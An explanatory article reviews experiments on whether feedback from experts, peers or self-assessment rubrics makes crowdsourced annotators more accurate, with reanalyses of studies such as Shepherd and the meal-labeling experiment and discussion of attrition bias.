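# Experiments on Feedback and the Accuracy of Crowdsourced Annotation

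## What feedback to annotators is and how its effect is measured

In crowdsourced annotation, a buyer pays large numbers of people through an online platform to label data in short tasks. A crowd worker may outline the animals in a photograph, mark every disease named in a medical abstract, or choose the better of two answers from a chatbot. Companies and researchers use the labels to train and test computer systems, and errors in the labels carry over into those systems. In research on crowd work, feedback is information that workers get about the quality of work they have already done. Since about 2010, researchers have run controlled experiments that give feedback to some workers but not others, mostly on tasks with a known answer or a fixed list of criteria. Their main question is whether feedback makes workers more accurate. This is hard to determine because a group's average accuracy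 can rise without any member improving.

### How paid labeling works, and why workers seldom learn of their mistakes

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, was the best-known marketplace for two decades and hosted many of the experiments. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a buyer, called a requester, posted a batch of small tasks. A worker accepted one, followed the written instructions, submitted an answer and received another task like it. The requester then had 30 days to approve the work and pay for it, or to reject it and pay nothing. If the requester did neither, the work counted as approved. Amazon applied the same policy to the last outstanding tasks when the site closed, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026).

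Workers therefore learned very little from an approval, which could mean that someone had checked the answer or only that the waiting time had run out. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to keep the waiting time short so that workers were paid promptly, which is fair to workers but leaves less time to check the answers. *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg et al., 2018), a study for the International Labour Organization, put the average share of rejected work on Mechanical Turk at 1 percent for experienced American workers and 2 percent for Indian ones. Few labeling tasks have error rates that low, so workers were presumably paid for many wrong answers without being told of the errors.

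Workers learned more from rejections, though usually not what had gone wrong. A requester could give a reason in a message but did not have to, even though AWS's *reject_assignment* says such a message could improve the worker's later results. Almost nine in ten of the workers whom Berg et al. surveyed had had work rejected or payment refused, and only 12 percent thought all their rejections were justifiable. Some requesters collect three answers to the same item and let software reject any answer that differs from the other two, even if it is correct. A worker on CrowdFlower, another platform, complained of being expelled from tasks with no corrections marked, "so you do not even know where you made a mistake". Cost is one reason requesters stay silent. One of the larger ones told the researcher Lilly Irani that reading a worker's e-mail cost more than the task had paid. In an extreme case,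 a workers' group protested in Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* that a requester had rejected, without any comment, everything submitted from a batch of over 75,000 tasks.

Cost is only part of the explanation. The requester usually does not know the right answer either, which is why they are paying for a label. Requesters commonly deal with this by asking several people and taking the majority answer. One worker's mistakes are then outvoted, and nobody tells that worker about them.

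Much of this work has now moved to firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific. These firms sell curated workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks at a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Feedback can be much richer in such arrangements. For *SAM 3* (2025), an image-segmentation model, the research team met its labeling vendor every week to go over common mistakes, and the vendor gave feedback to each annotator. The team credits this with reducing repeat errors but describes no comparison group, so the claim rests on its impression. The old complaint also remains. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems of data workers in the United States.

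### Kinds of feedback

In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues sorted feedback by who gives it, how detailed it is and when it arrives. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) still used this scheme. The 2012 paper also tested expert assessment against self-assessment.

An expert, often the requester, knows what good work looks like. But expert time is expensive, and experts tend to underestimate how hard a task is for novices or explain it in terms novices don't know. Self-assessment costs far less. Workers judge their own finished work against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "I compared this product to others" for a product review. Once written, the rubric can serve any number of workers, as long as its criteria capture what matters in the task. In peer review, one worker judges another's work, so the number of reviewers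 grows with the amount of work, but their judgments vary a good deal.

Automatic feedback depends on gold questions, items whose answers the requester has fixed in advance. The requester mixes them in with the ordinary items, and software compares the worker's answers with the key. For example, in *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) showed workers three documents per page, of which one was a gold item, except on the first page, where all three were. Each gold question costs money and yields no new label. Requesters have mostly used gold questions to exclude workers who get too many wrong. Workers can also learn from them if they see the correct answer after a mistake. A requester who uses gold questions for both purposes at once will probably get better labels but cannot easily tell which use improved them.

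Feedback varies in how much information it gives the worker. Dow and colleagues observed that workers on most platforms learned only whether their work was accepted or rejected. A score is somewhat more informative, since a worker who scores 60 percent knows that something is wrong and roughly how badly, but not where the errors are. The correct answer shows the error on one item but leaves the worker to guess the rule behind it. An explanation gives the rule, which the worker can then apply to items that look quite different.

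The timing of feedback matters because crowd workers move on quickly. Workers who get feedback between two tasks are still thinking about the subject and can use it on the next task, but someone has to review their work within minutes. A reviewer who responds days later can take more care, but by then the worker may have forgotten the task, or may be working for someone else and unable to use the advice.

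### Why researchers compare feedback with worked examples

A worked example is an item shown with its solution and the steps that lead to it, which the worker reads without solving the item first. It is a form of instruction, because it contains nothing about the worker's own performance, but it is the main alternative to feedback. Both require items whose answers someone has already worked out, and both take up paid working time. The worked example has a practical advantage because a requester can prepare it once and show it to every worker before the first real label, whereas feedback can only be given after the worker has done something and a person or program has judged it.

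Even if workers who get corrections do better than workers who get nothing, a requester has no reason to build a correction system if ten minutes with good examples would help as much. Some experimenters, including some who used web-search tasks, have therefore compared corrections with examples. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, the particular items chosen for training can bias later answers. This is a risk with both methods, because a worker who has seen only easy or only unusual cases may learn a rule that is wrong for the rest.

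### The basic experiment

Simply comparing workers who got feedback with workers who did not is unreliable. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year as they wrote test conversations for chatbots that answer from documents. In-house annotators talked with the researchers directly, while annotators from an outside service got all their feedback through an intermediary. The in-house group wrote better conversations, but it also spent more time on the task and was paid by the hour, while the outside group was paid per task. Since the groups were not randomly assigned, the feedback could account for all of the difference in quality or very little of it.

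Random assignment removes this doubt. In the basic design, all workers first label a set of items without help to establish their starting accuracy. Experimenters then randomly assign them to a feedback group or a control group. Both groups label more items, but only the feedback group learns how it did. Finally, all workers label new items without feedback, and the share each worker labels correctly is that worker's unassisted accuracy. The items must be new because workers who have seen an answer can repeat it from memory. Similarly, a worker who improves an answer after reading a comment may do no better on the next item.

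The gain from feedback is the change in the feedback group minus the change in the control group:

gain = (feedback group after − feedback group before) − (control group after − control group before)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent in the feedback group and from 70 to 73 percent in the control group, the gain from feedback is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. The control group's 3 points are subtracted because they would have appeared without feedback, perhaps through practice or because the final items were easier. Practice alone seems to do little over the long run. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) tracked workers who had each completed more than 100 tasks describing images, answering questions about them or verifying others' answers, and found that their accuracy, measured by majority votes of other workers, hardly changed.

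Random assignment is difficult to maintain on crowd platforms. Ramírez and colleagues ran 16 versions of a text-classification task on the platform Figure Eight without special controls and collected answers from 631 workers. They found that 38 percent of the workers returned, working faster the second time but no more accurately, and 30 percent crossed from one condition into another. Their study concerned highlighted text, where crossing does moderate harm. It could do much more harm in a feedback experiment, because workers who had just received corrections would use what they learned in the control group and shrink the measured gain. To prevent crossing, Ramírez and colleagues identified each worker's browser and had their own server assign conditions and block repeat visits.

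### Learning, effort and departure

Even with random assignment, the feedback group can score higher because its annotators learned, because they tried harder, or because the less accurate ones left.

Effort can change accuracy even when workers have learned nothing. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked the centers of cells in images, and some knew that no one would check their marks. The share of cells marked to within two pixels was 7.2 percent lower in that group. Feedback can motivate workers because it shows them that somebody is looking at their work. Researchers can hold effort constant by telling the control group that its work will be graded too. The final items without feedback also help, but only partly, because a worker who has been corrected for an hour may stay careful out of habit or for fear of losing the payment.

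Departure is the hardest of the three to see. In an invented example, 100 workers receive feedback. Half are 90 percent accurate and half are 50 percent accurate, so their mean accuracy is 70 percent. Forty of the weaker workers find the feedback discouraging and leave. The remaining 50 strong and 10 weak workers have a mean accuracy of (50 × 90 + 10 × 50) / 60 = 83.3 percent. The mean has risen by more than 13 points although no worker became more accurate. If the control group has kept all its members and stands at 70 percent, feedback will appear to have greatly improved the workers' accuracy.

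Researchers call this loss of participants attrition, and it has produced misleading findings. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, asked online participants to imagine applying either eyeliner or aftershave. Collins recounts in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* that those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less than those who finished the aftershave task. More men had quit the eyeliner task, so women made up 43 percent of those who finished it, compared with 30 percent in the aftershave group. In another of Zhou and Fishbach's studies, nobody left the control group, but 36 percent left the group that had to justify their views on gun control in writing. Most of those who left opposed gun control, so the writing exercise seemed to have changed people's minds.

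The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The research-methods blog Data Colada describes a replication in which conscientious participants were more likely to abandon a demanding writing task. Feedback that requires a lot of extra work could similarly lead careful workers to quit, hiding a real improvement.

Requesters deliberately introduce the same distortion when they remove weak workers. For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), the research team checked 20 trial annotations from each worker, dropped two workers and gave the others further feedback. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), applicants got immediate feedback on a trial text, and only those with at least 50 percent accuracy could continue. These are sensible ways to get good labels, but neither can show what the feedback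 contributed. Selection can also be mistaken for the effect of practice. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), workers who annotated a hundred or more abstracts averaged 0.791 on a combined measure of precision and completeness, against 0.764 for all workers, but this may be because the better workers stayed longer.

### Guarding against attrition

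The best protection against bias from dropout is to analyze everyone randomly assigned to a group, whether or not they stayed. In the invented example, if a researcher paid the 40 workers who left to return and label the final items, the mean accuracy for all 100 workers would be 70 percent and the measured effect would be zero. Comparing workers' scores before and after feedback also helps. The 60 who stayed averaged 83.3 percent both times, so their accuracy did not change. This check is weaker than it seems, because the workers who left might have responded to feedback differently.

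When the leavers cannot be reached, a researcher can still work out how much they could change the result. *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) describes two methods for this. The more cautious one assigns the leavers the worst possible scores, then the best. If all 40 leavers had got everything wrong, the feedback group's mean would be 50 percent, and if they had got everything right, it would be 90. Against a control group at 70, the effect lies between −20 and +20 points, so the researcher can no longer conclude that feedback improved accuracy.

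A method due to the economist David Lee assumes that feedback may drive workers away but never keeps anyone who would otherwise have left. The 60 who stayed would then have stayed in the control group too, so they should be compared with the 60 of the 100 control workers who would also have stayed if given feedback. Nobody knows which 60 those are, so the analyst makes the comparison twice, with the most accurate 60 and with the least accurate 60. These groups average 83.3 and 56.7 percent, which puts the effect between 0 and 26.7 points for workers who would stay either way. The true effect, zero, is the lower end of that range.

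Workers who quit before they know which group they are in cannot be reacting to the feedback, so their absence limits how widely the result applies but leaves the comparison fair. Zhou and Fishbach halved attrition by explaining to participants why quitting midway causes trouble and having them write out a promise to answer the open questions. Lo and colleagues examined 131 articles in a journal devoted to political experiments and found that 60 percent never mentioned attrition. Dow and colleagues reported losing more workers from the two groups with assessment than from the group without it, and they acknowledged that their result may reflect both real learning and the departure of weak workers.

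## Assessment against a rubric by an expert or by the worker

Dow and colleagues tested whether crowd workers improve as much by assessing themselves as they do with an expert's help. They ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk over seven days in May 2011, using Shepherd, a system they had built. Workers wrote reviews of six products they owned. One group got no assessment, one judged its own reviews against a rubric, and one got an expert's judgment while still working. The self-assessors ended with the highest average rating, but by then most of them had left or were missing from the analysis, so it is hard to tell how much anyone learned.

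### The Shepherd experiment

Each worker picked six of twenty product categories, such as phones or game consoles, and earned $1.50 for finishing all six reviews, whatever their quality. Shepherd assigned 207 workers to the three groups in rotation. Everyone first read the same instructions, which gave the rubric's main points and examples of good and bad reviews, so even the group without assessment knew roughly what the researchers wanted.

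The rubric listed ten features of an effective review, such as naming the product fully, assessing its value, giving both good and bad points, comparing it with other products and including a personal story. The assessor ticked the features present and gave an overall rating from 1 (poor) to 9 (excellent). Self-assessors used the same list, worded in the first person. The expert could also write free-form comments, so the workers the expert assessed got specific advice that the self-assessors did not.

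Self-assessors filled in the rubric right after writing each review. The expert assessed each review while the worker was writing the next one, so workers saw the expert's assessment of their first review just before starting their third. Both groups could then revise the assessed review. Workers without assessment went straight to the next product and could not revise.

The expert, a member of the research team, spent about 60 hours rating every review from all three groups without knowing which group each came from. The expert rated only the original texts, so workers could not raise a review's rating by revising it in response to advice. To measure the effect on later work, Dow and colleagues included reviews 2 to 6 from the self-assessment group, reviews 3 to 6 from the expert group, and all six from the group without assessment.

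| | No assessment | Self-assessment | Expert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who entered | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Workers analyzed | 49 | 20 | 36 |
| Attrition | 47% | 78% | 61% |
| Mean expert rating (1 to 9) | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating per successive review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Reviews revised | not possible | 24.8% | 56.5% |

The self-assessors averaged 0.66 points higher than the group without assessment, and the expert group averaged 0.32 points higher. The difference between self-assessment and expert assessment could be due to chance. Self-assessors also improved by an estimated 0.25 points per review (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.44), or 1.25 points between the first review and the sixth. The expert group improved more slowly and may not have improved at all, since the interval for its slope ran from −0.03 to 0.23.

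Expert assessment had a clearer effect on revision. Workers in that group revised more than half of their reviews and changed an average of 165 characters, compared with 92 for self-assessors. One worker's iPod review rose from a rating of 5 to 7 after the worker added the missing points. A copy editor who did not know which versions were revised gave the revised reviews an average rating of 5.87 and the originals 5.58. Dow and colleagues suggest that workers may have revised because the comments were concrete or because they feared losing their pay. The revision percentages seem to come from a larger pool of reviews than the main comparison, since the 60 reviews that self-assessors revised are 24.8 percent of 242, and the main comparison included only 101 of their reviews.

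Self-assessors were poor judges of their own work. They rated their reviews 7.9 on average, while the expert rated the same reviews 6.1, and they ticked 3.2 more of the ten features than the expert did. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the expert's (0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking), so a requester could not have used them to decide which workers to keep.

### How far to trust the result

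Only 20 of the 67 workers assigned to self-assessment entered the analysis, compared with 49 of the 67 who got no assessment. The researchers removed 25 workers for plagiarism and 52 whose breaks had kept the expert from assessing them in time. They also removed 25 who quit before assessment could have affected their work, but only from the two groups with assessment. Workers who wrote a review or two and left therefore counted in the group without assessment. If such workers write worse reviews, including them would by itself have lowered that group's average.

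To estimate roughly how much selection could matter, suppose that self-assessment improved nobody's writing, but that only the best 20 of the 49 workers in the comparison group would have put up with it. If workers' averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, those 20 would score about 0.66 points above the average of all 49, which is the entire difference between the groups. A standard deviation of 0.7 is plausible because single reviews in the comparison group had one of 1.19, and averages of about five reviews vary less. Actual selection is unlikely to be this exact, but it could still explain a good part of the difference.

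The slopes are better evidence because they follow the same workers from one review to the next. The 20 self-assessors contributed about five reviews each, so few can have dropped out midway. They also spent about as long on each original review as workers without assessment (359 seconds versus 352), which makes it less likely that they tried harder. Still, the workers who stayed may have been those most willing to learn from a rubric. The experiment also had no final review without assessment, so the self-assessors always knew that another checklist was coming.

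The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Dow and colleagues report that the three groups' ratings differed at p < 0.05, but their test statistic, F = 3.02 with 2 and 102 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual threshold. Their pairwise comparisons look stronger but understate the uncertainty, because they treat every review as independent when reviews by the same worker tend to be similar.

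The researchers also paid other crowd workers two cents per assessment to rate the reviews against the same rubric. After discarding assessments made in under 20 seconds, they had 2,229 assessments from 408 raters. These showed no significant difference between the groups in overall rating or number of features present. Crowd ratings are noisy, and these agreed only slightly with the expert's (a weighted kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so they could have missed a real improvement. Noise does not explain as well why the expert's own counts of rubric features did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the expert's overall ratings did.

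The gain of 0.66 rating points, if it is real, was a gain in writing and can't be converted into a percentage of correct labels, because a product review has no correct answer. A writer who learns that good reviews mention drawbacks can add one to any review and score higher, but a labeler has to get each new item right, and a general reminder helps only if the mistakes come from forgetting something. The experiment shows that some paid strangers will assess their own work against a rubric, and it gives some reason to think that their next piece of work improves, but it doesn't show whether labels would become more accurate.

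### Feedback combined with selection

Ten years later, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger experiment in which expert judgment had a more demanding role. It compared four protocols for collecting difficult reading-comprehension questions, which researchers use to test language models. Mechanical Turk workers were randomly assigned to the protocols, and their task was again to write. They read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, each with four possible answers. A good question had to be hard but still have one clearly correct answer.

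The baseline group only wrote questions. The justification group also explained in one to three sentences how a reader would find the right answer and what made the question challenging. The researchers intended this to prompt self-assessment, though the workers had no rubric to fill in.

Workers in the expert group went through a much longer process:

1. They took a tutorial with two quizzes on what makes a good question, with immediate feedback on the first quiz. They then wrote trial questions, which three experts graded. The top 60 percent of workers could continue.
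2. They wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, three experts graded at least four questions per worker. Their rubric asked whether the question was answerable and unambiguous, how closely one had to read the passage, how creative the question was, and whether the wrong answers were distracting.
3. The top 80 percent after each round moved on and got a bonus, which rose from $5 to $10 over the three rounds. They also got a message comparing their difficulty and creativity scores with the average, quoting any ambiguous questions and listing their best- and worst-rated ones.

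Only 20 percent of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial qualified for the final round. The crowd group followed nearly the same steps, but experts graded only the tutorial and the first practice round. The researchers then promoted the best fifth of the workers to graders, who graded the remaining practice rounds, with five grades per question.

Each protocol yielded about 1,500 final questions. Other workers answered them, and the researchers collected ten answers to each question in a sample of about 500 per protocol. They compared human accuracy with that of two language models of the time, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. A large gap between people and a model means the questions are clear to people but hard for the model. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, first for the whole sample and then for questions on which the human answers were unanimous.

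| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whole sample | 8.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| UnifiedQA, whole sample | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa, unanimous questions | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| UnifiedQA, unanimous questions | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Cost per final question, training included | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |

On the unanimous questions, the gap for the expert group was about twice the baseline gap with both models. On the whole sample, the expert group had no advantage with UnifiedQA. Nangia and colleagues prefer the unanimous questions because a question can look difficult when it is merely unclear. This is reasonable, but it excludes more of the expert group's questions, since people agreed unanimously on 58 percent of that group's sampled questions and 71 percent of the baseline's. The protocol produced harder questions but also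 more questions on which people disagreed, a tradeoff that is good for building a difficult test but would be poor for getting consistent labels.

Crowd judgments were not an adequate substitute for expert ones, even though the graders were among the best workers and had the same rubric. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 among experts and 0.33 among the crowd graders. The crowd group's questions became harder mainly after the first practice round, the only one that experts had graded. Each final question cost $5.00 with crowd grading and $4.23 with the expert protocol, including the cost of the experts' time.

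Written justifications had no measurable effect on difficulty. The researchers read 100 of them and found that about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, nearly all of them trivial remarks that would fit any question. Nobody had checked the justifications or paid more for good ones. The result is therefore evidence against asking for explanations and then ignoring them, but only weak evidence about self-assessment that workers take seriously.

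The experiment does not separate feedback from selection. After each practice round, all the workers who qualified for the next round got a feedback message, and no one else did. Unlike the baseline group, the expert group also had a tutorial, more practice and bonuses for qualifying. Its better questions could have come from any of these, or from keeping only the best fifth of the workers. The expert and crowd groups both had the tutorial, the practice and the bonuses, but comparing them does not isolate feedback either, because expert grades would improve both the advice workers got and the choice of who stayed. To isolate feedback, researchers would have to send it to a random half of the workers in each round and keep everyone, or at least compare the final group's early questions with its later ones.

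A related experiment with much less selection, *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021), asked workers to write sentences that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given a short text. The workers were divided into three groups matched on a pre-test, and only eight of the 99 who took part over five weekly rounds were disqualified. In two groups, linguists studied each week's sentences, banned overused words and offered small bonuses for harder constructions, such as sentences that drew on background knowledge. Language models scored about 5 points lower on these groups' sentences than on the baseline group's, so the data became harder without heavy selection. One of the two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom and got individual comments there, but this had no measurable effect on the data.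 This suggests that the linguists contributed mostly through the new rules, though the bonuses may have helped too.

### Why self-assessment can match an expert, and when it should fail

An expert assessor needs to know the standard for good work and to judge whether a piece of work meets it. Anyone can learn the standard from a rubric, so an expert adds little if the work is also easy to check. For example, the writer of a product review can see as well as anyone whether it compares the product with a rival. Workers can also apply the rubric as soon as they finish, without waiting for an expert.

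Some evidence suggests that a rubric can substitute for expertise when people judge the work of others. Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016), in *Almost an Expert*, had 24 novices and 12 design experts critique students' designs for a weather display, with or without a list of design principles from the course instructors. The students rated the helpfulness of each critique from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. Novices averaged 5.76 without the list and 6.69 with it, close to the 6.79 that experts averaged without it. The list made little difference for experts, who presumably already knew the principles.

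These figures somewhat overstate the quality of the novices' work, because the critiques that students rated included the instructors' description of the chosen principle. The rubric listed what to look for, but Yuan and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the top-rated critiques from novices who used it gave a strong reason for their advice, compared with about half of those from experts.

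Workers in the Shepherd experiment heavily overrated their own reviews, so the rubric must have worked in some way other than giving them an accurate view of those reviews. Perhaps reading the ten features after each review reminded them what to put in the next one, since the instructions had mentioned the main points only once, at the start. If so, workers who reread the list without scoring themselves would have improved as much. Dow and colleagues had no such group. The number of features present did not rise significantly, which counts against this explanation.

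Reminders should help workers who know the rules but skip steps. For example, a worker who outlines animals in photographs could benefit from a reminder to check whether the outline includes the tail, or whether a second animal is in the background. The worker can answer either question by looking at the photograph again.

Requesters can also make workers look again without asking them to grade themselves. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only gave a judgment, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. Compared with expert labels for 700 pages, single judgments were correct 65 percent of the time without the excerpt and 80 percent with it. When workers had to distinguish three levels of relevance, the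 figures were 47 percent without the excerpt and 64 percent with it. Experienced workers took 27 seconds per page without the excerpt and 29 with it.

Asking for an excerpt probably succeeded where the free-form justifications of Nangia and colleagues failed because workers have to find a new excerpt for every page, and software can check that the page contains it. The exception is pages with no suitable text, for which workers could enter a fixed string. Both versions of McDonnell and colleagues' task paid five cents, so the more demanding one may also have put off careless workers. The workers got no feedback, and nobody tested them afterwards without the excerpt requirement, so the gain of 15 points is evidence about how workers label while they have to supply an excerpt, not about what they learn.

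Self-assessment will probably fail when workers lack the skill needed to apply the rubric. The crowd graders in Nangia and colleagues' experiment had explicit criteria but still disagreed about which questions were ambiguous, difficult or creative. Dow and colleagues cite education research in which self-assessment helped less when rubrics were complex or used specialist language. Weak performers also tended to overrate themselves, so the workers who most need to find their errors are the least likely to report them.

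Self-assessment probably also fails when a worker believes something false. Suppose a worker marking diseases in medical abstracts thinks that migraine is only a symptom. The worker leaves it unmarked, then reads the criterion "I marked every disease" and ticks it. More time and care would not change the answer, and ticking every criterion after each abstract might even make the worker more confident. A more detailed rubric could prevent this mistake, but only if the requester foresaw it. Otherwise, someone who knows the right answer has to point out the error, as experts did for workers who labeled meals.

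## Corrections from experts and from other workers

Corrections from an expert can make crowd workers more accurate on a task with right and wrong answers, at least for a short time. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers to match the ingredients of photographed meals to nutrients. Workers' accuracy rose by about 7.5 percentage points after they saw a dietitian's corrections. Of four cheaper kinds of feedback from other workers, one may have helped a little and the other three had no measurable effect.

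### The meal-labeling experiment

Each task showed a photograph of a meal and listed its ingredients. For every ingredient, the worker ticked the nutrients it contained, choosing from carbohydrate, protein, fat and fiber. Most common foods contain at least a trace of all four, so workers also had to know which amounts matter in a diet. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of boxes, ticked or empty, that matched the dietitian's answers. Workers started at 76 percent, whereas random ticking would give about 50.

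The experiment had 240 workers in six groups, and each worker labeled 20 meals. Workers got no feedback on the first five meals. On the next ten, five of the six groups got feedback after each answer and could then change the answer. Workers again got no feedback on the last five meals, which measured their unassisted accuracy. A worker's gain was their accuracy on the last five meals minus their accuracy on the first five.

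The final meals were new, but they included some ingredients from earlier meals. With the dietitian's help, the researchers had chosen five ingredients that people often misjudge: beans, cheese, avocado, nuts and corn. Each appeared in three different meals, once before the feedback, once during it and once after.

To prepare the feedback from other workers, the researchers had 30 people label all 20 meals without help. Another 75 workers then judged the five most common answers for each ingredient and explained what was wrong with those they rejected.

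Beans show how the groups differed. The dietitian's answer was carbohydrate, fiber and protein. Suppose a worker ticked only protein, as 14 percent did. Two of the four boxes were then right, protein because it was ticked and fat because it was empty, for a score of 50 percent. What the worker saw next depended on the group:

- **Expert correction:** the dietitian's answer next to the worker's own, with the two correct boxes in green and the two wrong ones in red, and a comment explaining the right answer.
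- **Majority verdict:** whether most of the judges considered the answer correct, with an explanation if they did not.
- **Majority verdict with vote count:** the same verdict, plus how many judges had agreed with it, such as four out of five.
- **Most popular answer:** the answer that the largest number of earlier workers had given, with no indication of whether it was right. For beans it was right, although only 21 percent had chosen it.
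- **Distribution of answers:** a chart of all the answers that earlier workers had given and how common each one was.
- **Control:** nothing except the next meal.

The paper is inconsistent about the second most popular answer for beans. Its table lists protein alone, at 14 percent, while its text describes a tie at 21 percent between the right answer and one that left out carbohydrate.

### What the corrections achieved

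The table gives the average gain in percentage points, first for all ingredients and then for the five that appeared at every stage.

| Feedback on the ten middle meals | All ingredients | Five repeated ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −0.59 | 0.17 |
| Expert correction | 7.48 | 11.10 |
| Majority verdict | −0.18 | 1.19 |
| Majority verdict with vote count | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| Most popular answer | 1.56 | 1.59 |
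| Distribution of answers | 2.98 | 3.00 |

If the expert group began near the overall average of 76 percent, it had about 24 percent of boxes wrong. Its gain of 7.48 points would then have removed nearly a third of those errors, which is a large effect for ten corrected meals.

Mamykina and colleagues tested whether each group's gain differed from zero, but did not compare it with the control group's gain. The published figures allow a rough comparison, because dividing each gain by its test statistic gives its standard error. On this estimate, the expert group gained 8.1 points more than the control group, with a 95 percent interval of about 4.6 to 11.5, so the corrections helped.

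The case for showing workers the distribution of answers is much weaker. That group gained an estimated 3.6 points more than the control group, but the interval runs from about 0.3 to 6.9. The experiment tested four kinds of peer feedback, so one of them could easily have done this well by luck. The paper describes a correction for multiple tests, but the p-value it reports for this group, 0.02, is what the test statistic gives without correction. Adjusting for six tests raises it to about 0.1. The group also gained only 1.4 points more than the workers who saw just the most popular answer, a difference that chance could easily explain.

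The control group has a flaw too. It consisted of the 30 workers who had supplied the first answers, so the researchers recruited it before the other five groups. However, the earlier recruitment can't explain the success of expert correction, because the expert group also gained 7.7 points more than the majority-verdict group, which took part in the same phase.

Memory probably explains part of the 11.1-point gain on repeated ingredients. Workers who had seen the dietitian's answer for beans only had to tick the same three boxes when beans appeared in another dish. A requester might be satisfied with that, because beans will keep appearing in photographs of meals. But the gain does not show that workers became better at judging foods they had not been corrected on.

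The gain of 7.48 points includes the repeated ingredients, so memory affects it as well. The 20 meals contained 60 ingredients, or three per meal, which suggests that about a third of those in the last five meals were repeated. In that case, the expert group gained roughly (7.48 − 11.1/3) × 3/2 = 5.7 points on the other ingredients. Some of these may also have appeared in the corrected meals, since bread and oil are in many dishes, so even 5.7 points may overstate how much the learning carried over to unfamiliar foods.

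The experiment also can't show which part of the expert's feedback mattered, because workers in that group saw the right answer, read an explanation and had a chance to fix their own answer all at once.

### Why majority verdicts failed

Mamykina and colleagues say that verdicts from peers reduced accuracy, but the changes of −0.18 and −0.40 points are too small to distinguish from zero. Still, the majority verdicts did not clearly help, even though they were right 81 percent of the time. Mamykina and colleagues suggest that workers came to doubt what they knew because the verdicts on beans, avocado and nuts were consistently incorrect. In their own results, however, the verdicts were right 85 percent of the time for beans, 74 percent for avocado and 63 percent for nuts. There is also little sign of growing doubt among workers who saw only the majority verdict, whose ratings of their own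 ability fell by just 0.05 on a five-point scale.

A more likely reason is that a verdict contains far less information than a correction. Four boxes can be ticked or left empty in 16 ways. The dietitian's answer specifies one of these combinations, while a verdict of "incorrect" only rules one out, leaving 15. The judges' explanations could narrow these down, but the judges were ordinary workers whose individual verdicts were right only 70 percent of the time. A worker who already knew the answer also learns nothing from a verdict of "correct", even when it is accurate.

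The 81 percent figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the judges assessed the five most common answers for each ingredient and at most one of the five could be right. If the figure counts each answer once, a judge who rejected everything would have scored about 80 percent, so the verdicts may have been only slightly more useful than telling every worker that every answer was wrong.

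The verdicts were least accurate for nuts. The dietitian's answer was all four nutrients, which only 4 percent of workers gave. The most popular answer, fat and protein, came from 37 percent. Since nearly everyone was wrong, judges who were right only 63 percent of the time must have approved quite a few wrong answers, presumably because they shared the usual misconception. Workers who made a common mistake were thus the most likely to have it confirmed. The verdicts were most accurate for corn (94 percent) and cheese (92 percent), where the most popular answer was already right and workers needed less help.

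If seeing the distribution of answers did help, it was probably because workers mostly left nutrients out and seldom added wrong ones. Different people left out different nutrients, so other people's answers could remind a worker of something missing. For example, the right answer for avocado was fiber and fat. Fiber alone was the most popular answer, at 22 percent, followed by protein alone at 16 percent and fat alone at 13 percent. Seeing only the most popular answer would not help a worker who had ticked only fiber. Seeing the full distribution could prompt that worker to consider fat, but also protein, which the dietitian did not count.

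This advantage depends on the task. When a label is a simple yes or no, such as whether migraine is a disease, a chart of other people's answers only shows which answer most of them chose, so if most workers are wrong, the chart will reinforce the error.

### Learning by reviewing other people's work

The judges in the meal experiment may have learned something themselves, though nobody tested them afterwards. In *Reviewing versus Doing*, Zhu, Dow and colleagues (2014) had already compared workers who reviewed other people's work with workers who did more of the task. The reviewers got no assessment of their own work. According to Mamykina and colleagues, reviewing improved the reviewers' later performance, and those who reviewed in interactive teams improved most.

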